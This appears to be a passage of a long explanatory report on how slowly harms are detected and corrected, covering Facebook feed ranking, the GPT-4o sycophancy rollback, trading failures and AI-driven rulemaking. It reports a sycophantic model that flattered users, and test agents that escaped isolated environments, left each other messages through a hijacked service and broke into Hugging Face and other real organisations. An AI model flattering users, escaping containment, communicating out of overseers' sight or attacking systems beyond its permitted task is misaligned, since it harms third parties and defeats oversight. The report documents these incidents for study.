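Detection took up most of that time. According to the report carried by Canal Meio, Facebook's researchers began to suspect in April 2019, 15 months after the launch, that politicians were exploiting the angry face. They had little evidence until that November, when a study found angry reactions more common on misinformation and low-quality news. Staff then argued over whether the company should judge one emotion as worse than another. The company also weighed the effect on engagement. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on divisive content, proposed removing the boost for reshared posts more widely. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it substantially reduced meaningful social interactions, the measure that critics inside the company were questioning.

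Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave the internal documents to Congress and the US securities regulator. Most of the adjustments came before journalists published the documents, so publicity can't have caused those changes. But users, publishers and legislators had gone more than three years without the evidence Facebook's staff were discussing.

The documents are better evidence of what the ranking rewarded than of its effects on society. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80 per cent. But parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own choices, and BuzzFeed may also have had a motive to blame it, having lost 13 per cent of its traffic in the first half of 2018. A Facebook spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the platform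 existed.

### The 2020 election experiments

Academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested the political effects of their feeds during the 2020 US election. Andrew Guess of Princeton University and his colleagues randomly gave some users a feed with the newest posts first and left others with the usual algorithmic feed. The Facebook experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, and *Science* published the results in July 2023, 31 months after the experiment ended.

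Reason's *Our News Feeds Ourselves* (2023) reports that users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw fewer uncivil posts, but more political and untrustworthy content. Guess and his colleagues detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. A companion experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's researchers had blamed for spreading anger and falsehood. That did not reduce polarization either, and users learned less about politics.

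In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the algorithm had changed during the experiment by Guess and his colleagues. Around the election, Meta had made 63 temporary "break-glass", or emergency, changes to the feed, which Guess and his colleagues had not reported. Jackson (2024), in *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures*, explains that these changes were meant to slow viral posts and tighten the moderation of inflammatory ones. For part of the study, the users who kept the algorithm therefore had a version that restricted such posts more than usual.

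Bagchi and colleagues used a different set of Meta's data to estimate the effect of the emergency changes. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24 per cent after election day and stayed lower until early March. Guess and his colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Without the emergency changes, the algorithmic feed would still have shown roughly 32 per cent less than the chronological feed, assuming the changes caused the whole 24 per cent fall, did not affect the chronological feed and were in force for the 50 days of the experiment after the election. This estimate is uncertain because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the public does not know when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did.

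The null result on attitudes is harder to defend by recalculating, because a comparison with a temporarily calmer feed may not show how the ordinary feed affects people's politics. Guess and his colleagues had acknowledged in their article that another ranking system might have given different results. They answered the criticism in an accompanying online letter, according to Courthouse News. *Science* published a correction in December 2024, listed as Guess (2024), *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*.

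Guess and his colleagues registered their plan in advance, but no rule required Meta to register changes to its algorithm. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company under study could adjust its ranking to look better, though they do not show that Meta did so. The episode also shows how quickly Meta could change its feed when managers considered the danger urgent.

Results from the same project were still appearing in 2026. An article published that July, discussed in University of Technology Sydney's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), reported that most users saw little from sources that repeatedly post falsehoods, and that removing such content did not measurably change their beliefs. The data were more than five years old by then.

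### Experiments without the platform's help

Researchers have since found ways to study feeds without the company's cooperation. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American X users to keep either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Users could choose between the two in the app, so the researchers did not need X's permission.

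Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25 per cent of those moved to the algorithm considered the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed. Those moved were also more likely to share Republican priorities and to dislike Ukraine's president. Moving people from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect. Neither switch clearly changed which party people supported or how they felt about the other party.

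Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This would help explain why earlier experiments that switched the algorithm off found no effect. It also means a company might restore its old ranking without undoing the new one's effects. The evidence is limited because only about 1,200 participants had started with the chronological feed, and people who choose that feed may differ from other users.

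In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of 1,256 people on X. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to opponents or to democratic norms. After a week with far fewer of these posts, participants rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder. The plausible range for the warming effect is 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so it may be very small. Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to about three years of change in American partisan feeling.

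The researchers found no clear change in visits, reshares or likes. A platform's own test, with perhaps a million people in each group, might have detected one. But the company could not have learned from engagement figures alone that its users felt differently about their opponents.

| Experiment | Run | Published in a journal | Months from end to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues, Facebook and Instagram | September–December 2020 | July 2023 | 31 |
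| Gauthier and colleagues, X | July–September 2023 | February 2026 | 29 |
| Piccardi and colleagues, X | July–August 2024 | November 2025 | 15 |

The experiments took between ten days and three months. Gauthier and colleagues took almost fifteen months to submit their article, and the journal took nearly thirteen more to accept it. Piccardi and colleagues posted theirs online about three months after the experiment, so readers willing to rely on work that had not yet been peer reviewed could use the results a year before *Science* published the article.

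Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build feeds. Researchers randomly assigned 2,000 people there to one of three feed algorithms for eight weeks around the 2024 election. More diverse feeds reduced exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable, according to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026). Even with full control of the ranking, the team published about a year and a half later.

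The EU's Digital Services Act may give researchers more access to platform data. Approved researchers can request internal data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025. Platforms can ask for changes to a request that threatens security or trade secrets. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data. Bagchi and colleagues hoped the law would permit independent audits if governments enforced it properly. When they wrote, X and Reddit had become less open, and the Facebook dataset they used had not been updated since 2022. Access to stored data would shorten one stage of the work, but it would not by itself let researchers test a different ranking.

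### Proposals for faster evidence

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (2025), Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, and Nathan Matias, who studies technology at Cornell, argue that research on these harms is too slow to protect the public. The paper begins with the death of a 14-year-old girl in 2017. A London inquest found that online content had contributed to her death, but scientists are still debating whether and how digital technologies do harm.

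The University of Cambridge describes a cycle in which companies spend too little on safety research, leaving the work to academics who lack money and data. The academics cannot produce strong causal evidence in time, so governments find it harder to regulate, and companies then have even less reason to fund the research. Executives can also cite the missing evidence to justify doing nothing, as the lead industry did when it alone funded studies of leaded petrol.

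Orben and Matias propose a registry where the public could report harms, as some drivers already report crashes. They also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower standard of proof for starting to test a remedy. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts would set the standard, which would be lower still if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests. Researchers would test safer designs while still studying the harm. Independent bodies could also rank products by their potential for harm, as one such body does for chemicals.

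The lower standard of evidence is easier to defend for a test than for a ban. A mistaken test of a calmer feed might reduce engagement for a few weeks, but the company could then restore the old feed. The lower standard would also remove a company's advantage from withholding data. However, someone would need the legal power to make platforms run the tests. A registry will also mostly collect harms that people can recognise, and users would not notice that they had grown two degrees colder towards the other party.

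Faster research may still produce inconsistent results. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that observational studies of social media often find worrying associations, while randomized trials tend to produce small, conflicting or null results.

### The ChatGPT update withdrawn within days

A company can correct a fault much faster when users can see it. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, encouraged anger and urged impulsive actions.

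OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT's model on Friday 25 April. After seeing problems with its tone, staff changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, which reduced the problems. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Free users had it back by Tuesday 29 April, and paying users were due to follow later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

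OpenAI's pre-release tests had failed in much the same way as Facebook's. The company had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. It then tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the favourable results. It has since promised to block releases over behavioural faults even when the A/B tests look good.

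OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's flattery quickly because a single conversation could reveal it. Users could show one another examples, and journalists could reproduce them. The model's behaviour had changed suddenly, which left little doubt about the cause, and OpenAI still had the earlier version. The flattery also annoyed customers, which threatened the company's own interests. But the rollback removed only the sudden increase in flattery. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, and a milder form would have been much harder to notice.

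Diffuse harm can affect far more people without any of them noticing. Suppose a new ranking raises the share of users who feel persistently anxious from 10 per cent to 10.5 per cent. On a platform with 200 million users, that is a million extra people. None of them can tell whether they would have been anxious anyway, and other things in their lives will have changed at the same time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 58,000 people in each of two groups. Such a study would have more than twenty times as many participants as Gauthier and colleagues had, though it would be a small test for a large platform.

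The company could therefore detect such an effect by asking enough users how they felt and keeping the two groups separate for long enough. It has less reason to do this than to count comments, because it might have to give up a profitable change if it found harm. If it releases the new ranking to everyone first, it also loses the comparison group that would have made the harm easiest to measure.

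## Automated trading and AI agents that did harm before people intervened

Investigators have used logs from exchanges and computer networks to time two trading failures to the minute and several break-ins by AI systems to the day, whereas nobody can say on which day a ranking change began to make Facebook's users angrier. In all of these trading failures and break-ins, software acted faster than people responded. The investigations also give some idea of how long people took to notice the harm, understand it, decide what to do and tell those affected.

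### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On May 6, 2010, investors in American markets were already nervous about the Greek debt crisis when a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large companies' shares. The manager was hedging, so that if prices fell, gains on the contracts would offset losses on its shares. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the federal agencies that regulate futures and shares.

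The fund manager used a program set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. The sale took about 20 minutes. The same firm had earlier needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, when it traded partly by hand and used programs that took account of price.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts selling |
| 2:41 | Prices start to fall steeply |
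| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-speed trading firms trade over 27,000 contracts, but buy only about 200 more than they sell |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's software pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the E-mini soon begins to recover |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

High-speed firms bought many of the first contracts but soon tried to sell them. Regulators quoted in Mother Jones (2010) describe these firms passing contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund manager's program sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) attributes the crash to this feedback loop.

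Buyers were also withdrawing from the stock market. By 2:45:28, offers to buy the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 had fallen to a quarter of their morning level, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Many firms' systems automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, so staff could check what was happening. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny. PLANADVISER's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* records that the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous. They cancelled only trades at prices more than 60 per cent away from the earlier level, so an investor who had sold at half price still bore the loss.

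The five-second pause came from a *circuit breaker*, a preset rule that automatically halts activity when a measurement passes a limit. The pause gave buyers a moment to return, and it took effect without anyone having to work out why prices were falling. The timing makes it unlikely that prices would have turned then without the pause. The fund manager's program kept selling for more than five minutes afterward, while prices rose.

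CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, disputed the emphasis on the fund manager. It said the sale was legitimate hedging and made up only 1.3 per cent of E-mini volume that day and less than 9 per cent while the program ran. These percentages understate the sale's effect, because much of the volume was high-speed firms trading with one another. Apart from such short-term traders, sellers had sold about 80,000 contracts by 2:45 and buyers had bought about 50,000. The fund manager sold about 35,000 of those contracts, so without it sales and purchases would have roughly balanced, assuming everyone else had traded the same way. However, other sellers accounted for more than half of the sales.

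In 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with manipulating the E-mini market, partly by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. The charges reopened the argument about what had caused the 2010 flash crash. Regulators had taken nearly five months to publish their explanation, and people were still disputing it years after the market had recovered.

### Knight Capital

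Knight Capital, a large American broker, had no circuit breaker on the software that sent its orders to the exchanges. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began on 1 August. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. That server still had a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 programmers had moved the code that signalled to this function that an order was complete, without testing whether the function would still stop. The first orders under the new programme activated the old function.

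According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of other shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of trading.

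Staff had a chance to prevent this before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the old function and reported an error. Nobody had designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to any system that could block orders. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these trades were coming from.

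Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the software kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began to make the same error as the eighth. If the losses built up at an even rate, disconnecting the system after ten minutes would have limited them to about $100 million. The SEC thought that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the event, and Knight had up to five days to make one.

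Knight itself bore most of the known loss. But in 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10 per cent, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and others got better ones.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An *AI agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. In 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards and ran the tests in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. In July some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for material to help them complete the tests. They gained administrator-level access to part of its systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

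According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, one of the company's teams noticed around 26 May that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that a scientific panel set up by the United Nations concluded that the engineers did not understand the wider significance of this traffic until July.

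A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and found that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board. The staff on call still advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. The next day, responders took it offline after discovering that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again and built a new message board.

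OpenAI quickly fixed particular faults in one service, but the repair was too narrow to finish correcting the harm. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were helping one another.

Hugging Face detected the attack of 11–13 July itself and stopped it two days later, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

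OpenAI began to investigate its agents after another alert on 19 July. On 20 July it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to the attack, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI began containing its agents that day and announced its role on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

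Most of the evidence about the early warnings comes from OpenAI. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis in August, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the warnings in May and June and the company's response after the attack. Some details of the attack also changed during the investigations. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's reconstruction of 27 July counted 17,600 actions by the agents over four and a half days, but *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says Hugging Face later corrected the duration.

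### Anthropic's search of its records

OpenAI's announcement prompted another AI developer, Anthropic, to search the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

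| | OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful action | 11–13 July | From April |
| Detection | Hugging Face about 11 July; OpenAI on 19–20 July | 23–24 July |
| Containment | Hugging Face about 13 July; OpenAI from 20 July | Anthropic stopped its hacking tests on 23 July |
| Notice to victims | 20 July | 27 July, though one could not be reached |
| Public disclosure | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | 30 July |

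Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, but the earliest had happened at least twelve weeks before, and the records had been available throughout that time. Neither of the two victims Anthropic reached had noticed anything, and Anthropic was still helping them repair the damage when it published its account. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Anthropic later found a fourth incident.

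The most serious of the three breaches exposed several hundred rows from a company's working database. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry. The registry's automatic security system removed the package after about an hour, but it had already run on 15 real systems. In the third, the model ended its attack after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. An older model had continued in the same situation, so Anthropic could not rely on its models to stop themselves.

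### Where the time went

The slowest part of the response differed from case to case.

| | Noticing | Understanding | Deciding to stop | Telling those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Automatic | **Nearly five months, with the causes still in dispute** | Automatic | Prices were public |
| Knight Capital | At the market opening, after 89 minutes of unread emails | **Most of the 45 minutes, together with deciding** | No procedure for disconnecting | Trades and prices were public |
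| OpenAI | First signs seen about 26 May | **About 55 days, until 20 July** | Containment began on 20 July | 20 July |
| Anthropic | **At least 12 weeks for the earliest incidents** | About a day | Tests stopped on the day the review began | Three days after finding the incidents |

In OpenAI's case, it is hard to separate understanding the problem from deciding what to do about it. By 27 June responders knew that agents were using the service in ways nobody had intended, and a more cautious team could have stopped the test without knowing more. OpenAI has acknowledged that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. But stopping the test that day might not have prevented the attack, because other agents could have found the same route in a later test.

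These incidents are a poor guide to how often AI agents do harm or how quickly companies usually respond. A company may have nothing to announce if an automatic control blocks an agent within seconds. Other incidents may remain undiscovered, since two of the victims in the Anthropic incidents learned of the break-ins only because Anthropic looked for them. The known damage was also limited. Hugging Face could cancel stolen passwords, but it could not undo the exposure of data through them. An agent that interfered with a hospital's equipment could do permanent harm before any of these responses began.

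Slower software would have made a large difference at Knight, because even at a hundred trades a second it would have made fewer than 300,000 trades in 45 minutes. Speed mattered much less in the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, because a human intruder could have spent weeks on the same break-in and still finished before anyone read the records.

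## Whether AI will shorten institutional decisions

At Knight Capital and in the hacking tests, software acted within seconds because nobody had to approve each action. Most large decisions in companies and governments still go through drafting, review, consultation and signature. AI may speed up some of these steps far more than others, so the time a decision takes will depend mainly on the steps that stay slow.

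### The bottleneck calculation

Computer designers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a job they can share. Suppose AI makes a share p of a procedure run s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole procedure then runs

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster.

A ten-month procedure might involve six months of document work and four months of waiting for comments, meetings and signatures, so p is 0.6. If AI does the document work 20 times faster, that work takes about nine days and the whole procedure takes 4.3 months. This is about 2.3 times faster than before, and 93 per cent of the remaining time is waiting. Waiting is now the *bottleneck*, the slowest necessary step, which limits how much speeding up the other steps can shorten the procedure.

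| Document work | With four months of waiting | With one month of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| At the old speed | 10 months | 7 months |
| 20 times faster | 4.3 months | 1.3 months |
| 100 times faster | 4.1 months | 1.1 months |

After the first improvement, better AI would barely shorten the procedure, because four months of waiting would remain even if documents were produced instantly. But the organisation now has a stronger reason to reduce the waiting, since cutting three months of it would shorten the faster procedure by 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for the original.

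The formula assumes that the number of proposals stays the same. Suppose a legal department can read 20 proposals a month and receives 18. If AI lets other departments write three times as many, 54 arrive each month and the backlog grows by 34 a month. After a year, a new proposal joins a queue of about 400 and waits around 20 months. Decisions would therefore take longer unless the company hires more lawyers, accepts fewer proposals for review or has its lawyers read less of each one.

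### The case for persistent bottlenecks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that the slow steps will last, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest economic and social effects to take decades. A new AI method can appear suddenly, but it won't make much difference until someone builds a useful product with it and people change how they work.

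Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. They also describe a sepsis warning tool from the company Epic that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness. Regulators and laws often require caution with such tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect that to continue.

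Organisations also change slowly when safety is not at stake. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they rearranged their buildings and their workers' jobs around production lines. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so software cannot learn it by reading. Some knowledge comes only from experiments on people, such as drug trials, and societies limit how far these can expand.

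Some of the essay's evidence is now old. It cites a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. It also described AI's effect on real software engineering as modest, but later studies have found large increases in the amount of code. The comparison with electricity may also mislead, because a factory owner had to rebuild the factory, whereas a company can add AI to software its staff already use. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this puts AI in the same class as earlier technologies.

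Narayanan and Kapoor are also making a recommendation. In a later restatement on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they write that many of the limits on AI's power are, and should be, external to the AI systems. A legal duty or a safety committee is a limit of this kind, and it slows decisions only as long as people keep it in place.

### The case for compression

Competition gives companies a reason to drop a *human step*, a point in a procedure where a person must act before it can continue. If a company takes 4.3 months to launch a product and its rival takes 1.3 because software approves the safety file, the rival may win the customers. Managers at the slower company will then ask whether they still need the safety committee. A company that remembers Knight's losses may insist on a second check to protect itself, but it has less reason to keep a check that only protects outsiders.

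AI can also take over reviewing. Much of the waiting is for somebody's attention, and if AI can check a draft for legal faults, it can shorten that wait too. Suppose this accounts for two of the four months of waiting in the example. If AI shortens those two months by the same factor as the drafting, p rises to 0.8 and the procedure takes 2.4 months.

The remaining waits often come from rules, which governments can change or ignore. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process* (2025) reported that the Trump administration was repeatedly disregarding the usual requirement to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments. In one case, the president declared in an executive order that loosening the limits on water flow in showerheads needed no comment period. Officials didn't need AI to do this, but once AI lets them draft a rule in an afternoon, a two-month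 comment period will look like a much larger obstacle than it did when drafting took a year.

### Where the work piled up in software companies

Programmers have used AI more heavily than most other workers, and their tools record when each step of their work happens. To alter a shared program, a programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request. A colleague usually reads it and then approves it, comments or asks for corrections. The change takes effect after someone merges it into the program and releases a new version.

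*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told them to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on the tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 changes by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

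| | Before the rise | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Developers were writing 2.09 times as many changes as before. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so they had not simply split their work into smaller pieces. It is less certain how much of the increase AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it. The main estimate by He and colleagues is that AI multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither clearly distinguishable from chance, but the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

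Human reviewers could not keep up with the growing number of changes. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. People reviewed more changes in total, but the share of changes with a human reviewer fell from 89 to 68 per cent. That fall understates the growth in changes without one. For every 100 changes the company had once handled, about 11 had no human reviewer. By April 2026 it was handling 310, and roughly 99 of them had none, about nine times as many.

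The company had greatly increased its throughput but did not make careful decisions any faster. Before throughput rose, nine in ten of the changes that drew a reviewer's comment were finished within about 63 hours. That time rose to 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 hours in 2026. Changes labelled as AI-authored took about 22 per cent longer in total than others of similar size by the same developer. The company's overall times improved again only because more changes bypassed this kind of review.

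He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-authored changes did not need unusually many repairs. These measures would miss a security hole that nobody had found yet, or code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company was an unusually favourable place for AI, so most firms would probably see a smaller increase in output.

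Elsewhere the evidence on review is less consistent. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public code for AI research, people reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with such signs. That gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors account for much of it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review for AI-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-authored changes drew about 9 per cent more comments from people and took longer to review. In the last two studies, reviewers seem to have spent more effort on the AI-written changes they examined.

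Writing code faster is useful only if the code reaches users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier. Developers who used every generation of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180 per cent more commits, which are small saved sets of changes. They worked on 50 per cent more projects but released only 30 per cent more versions.

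Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and launching apps. As a rough calculation with the bottleneck formula, using AI to make commits 2.8 times as fast, with nothing else changed, would raise releases by 30 per cent if commits took up about 36 per cent of the work behind a release. Developers may also have put more into each release, so counting releases may understate the gain. But the number of users shows little sign of such a gain. New apps became more common in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

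These results support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that human steps limit the gains from AI. They also show how an organisation can weaken those steps without deciding to. He and colleagues' company had a target for more merged changes, and the volume of changes led to the loss of human review.

### AI in federal rulemaking and drug review

In December 2025 the US Department of Transportation showed more than 100 of its staff how Google's Gemini could draft regulations. According to the news organisation ProPublica, the presenter expected Gemini to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The document it produced in the demonstration appeared to lack the text of the regulation. At a meeting the next month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a goal of taking a rule from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, within 30 days. He told colleagues, "We want good enough."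 The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

Thirty days is a goal, not a measured time, and it covers only the start of the procedure. Public Citizen's average for economically significant rules was about two and a half years from first listing to final rule, and the Cato Institute's median from first published notice to final rule was 401 days. If the difference of about 510 days is the usual time before a notice, cutting it to 30 would leave about 430 days in all, most of them spent on later steps. The rule would take roughly half as long, or a little more once White House review is added. The two samples differ, so this is only an illustration, but the result is similar to the ten-month example.

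AI could shorten some of those later steps too. Caputo (2026) recounts in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments. Agencies often hire contractors to read and summarise comments, and AI will probably do this far faster, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses a generative AI tool to analyse comments. A proposed government tool called SweetREX could choose regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse the comments and write the final rule, according to Public Citizen, which opposes the plan. Each agency would decide how much human approval to require.

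Using AI to read public comments faster would not shorten the period in which people write them. Courts can also strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, which would cancel any time saved. That risk matters because, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation, agencies have mostly settled a rule before they invite comments, and interest groups comment mainly to preserve their arguments for a lawsuit. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports a warning from former officials that courts may overturn actions in which agencies used AI.

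Caputo, a law professor, hopes that AI will help agencies work through large records and help courts and Congress check the results. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, Broughel (2026) replies that agencies whose incentives haven't changed may use it to write better-looking justifications for the same decisions. Zerzan's remarks support Broughel's worry because they are about the number of rules and the speed of drafting. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers, so it had fewer people to catch Gemini's mistakes.

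Comparing rulemaking times with and without AI is difficult because agencies do not acknowledge using it for particular rules and AI-written text can go undetected. The law professor Bridget Dooling describes this problem in an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). She worries that people who want to challenge in court the rules written with AI will not know which rules those are, and researchers face the same obstacle.

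AI could read a drug application faster, but researchers running a one-year trial still have to follow patients for a year. The FDA's 2025 vouchers suggest that reorganizing a review, with documents submitted early and a one-day meeting, may matter as much as reading faster.

### Decisions that need outside consent

An organisation can take some decisions alone. An online shop can change its prices, Facebook can change its ranking formula, and a benefits office can change how it calculates debts, though a court may later stop it. Other decisions need consent from someone the organisation does not control, such as a drug regulator, a legislature or the owner of land that a railway has to cross.

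AI should sooner shorten decisions that an organization can make without outside approval. Managers who find that an internal committee has become the bottleneck can abolish it, give it less to read or let software do its work. The company that He and colleagues studied needed nobody's permission to let AI tools review most of its code. A company seeking approval for a merger can prepare its documents in a day, but it still has to wait for officials who gain nothing by deciding faster. Outsiders are also likely to learn about internal decisions later than about those that need approval, because nobody has to tell them beforehand.

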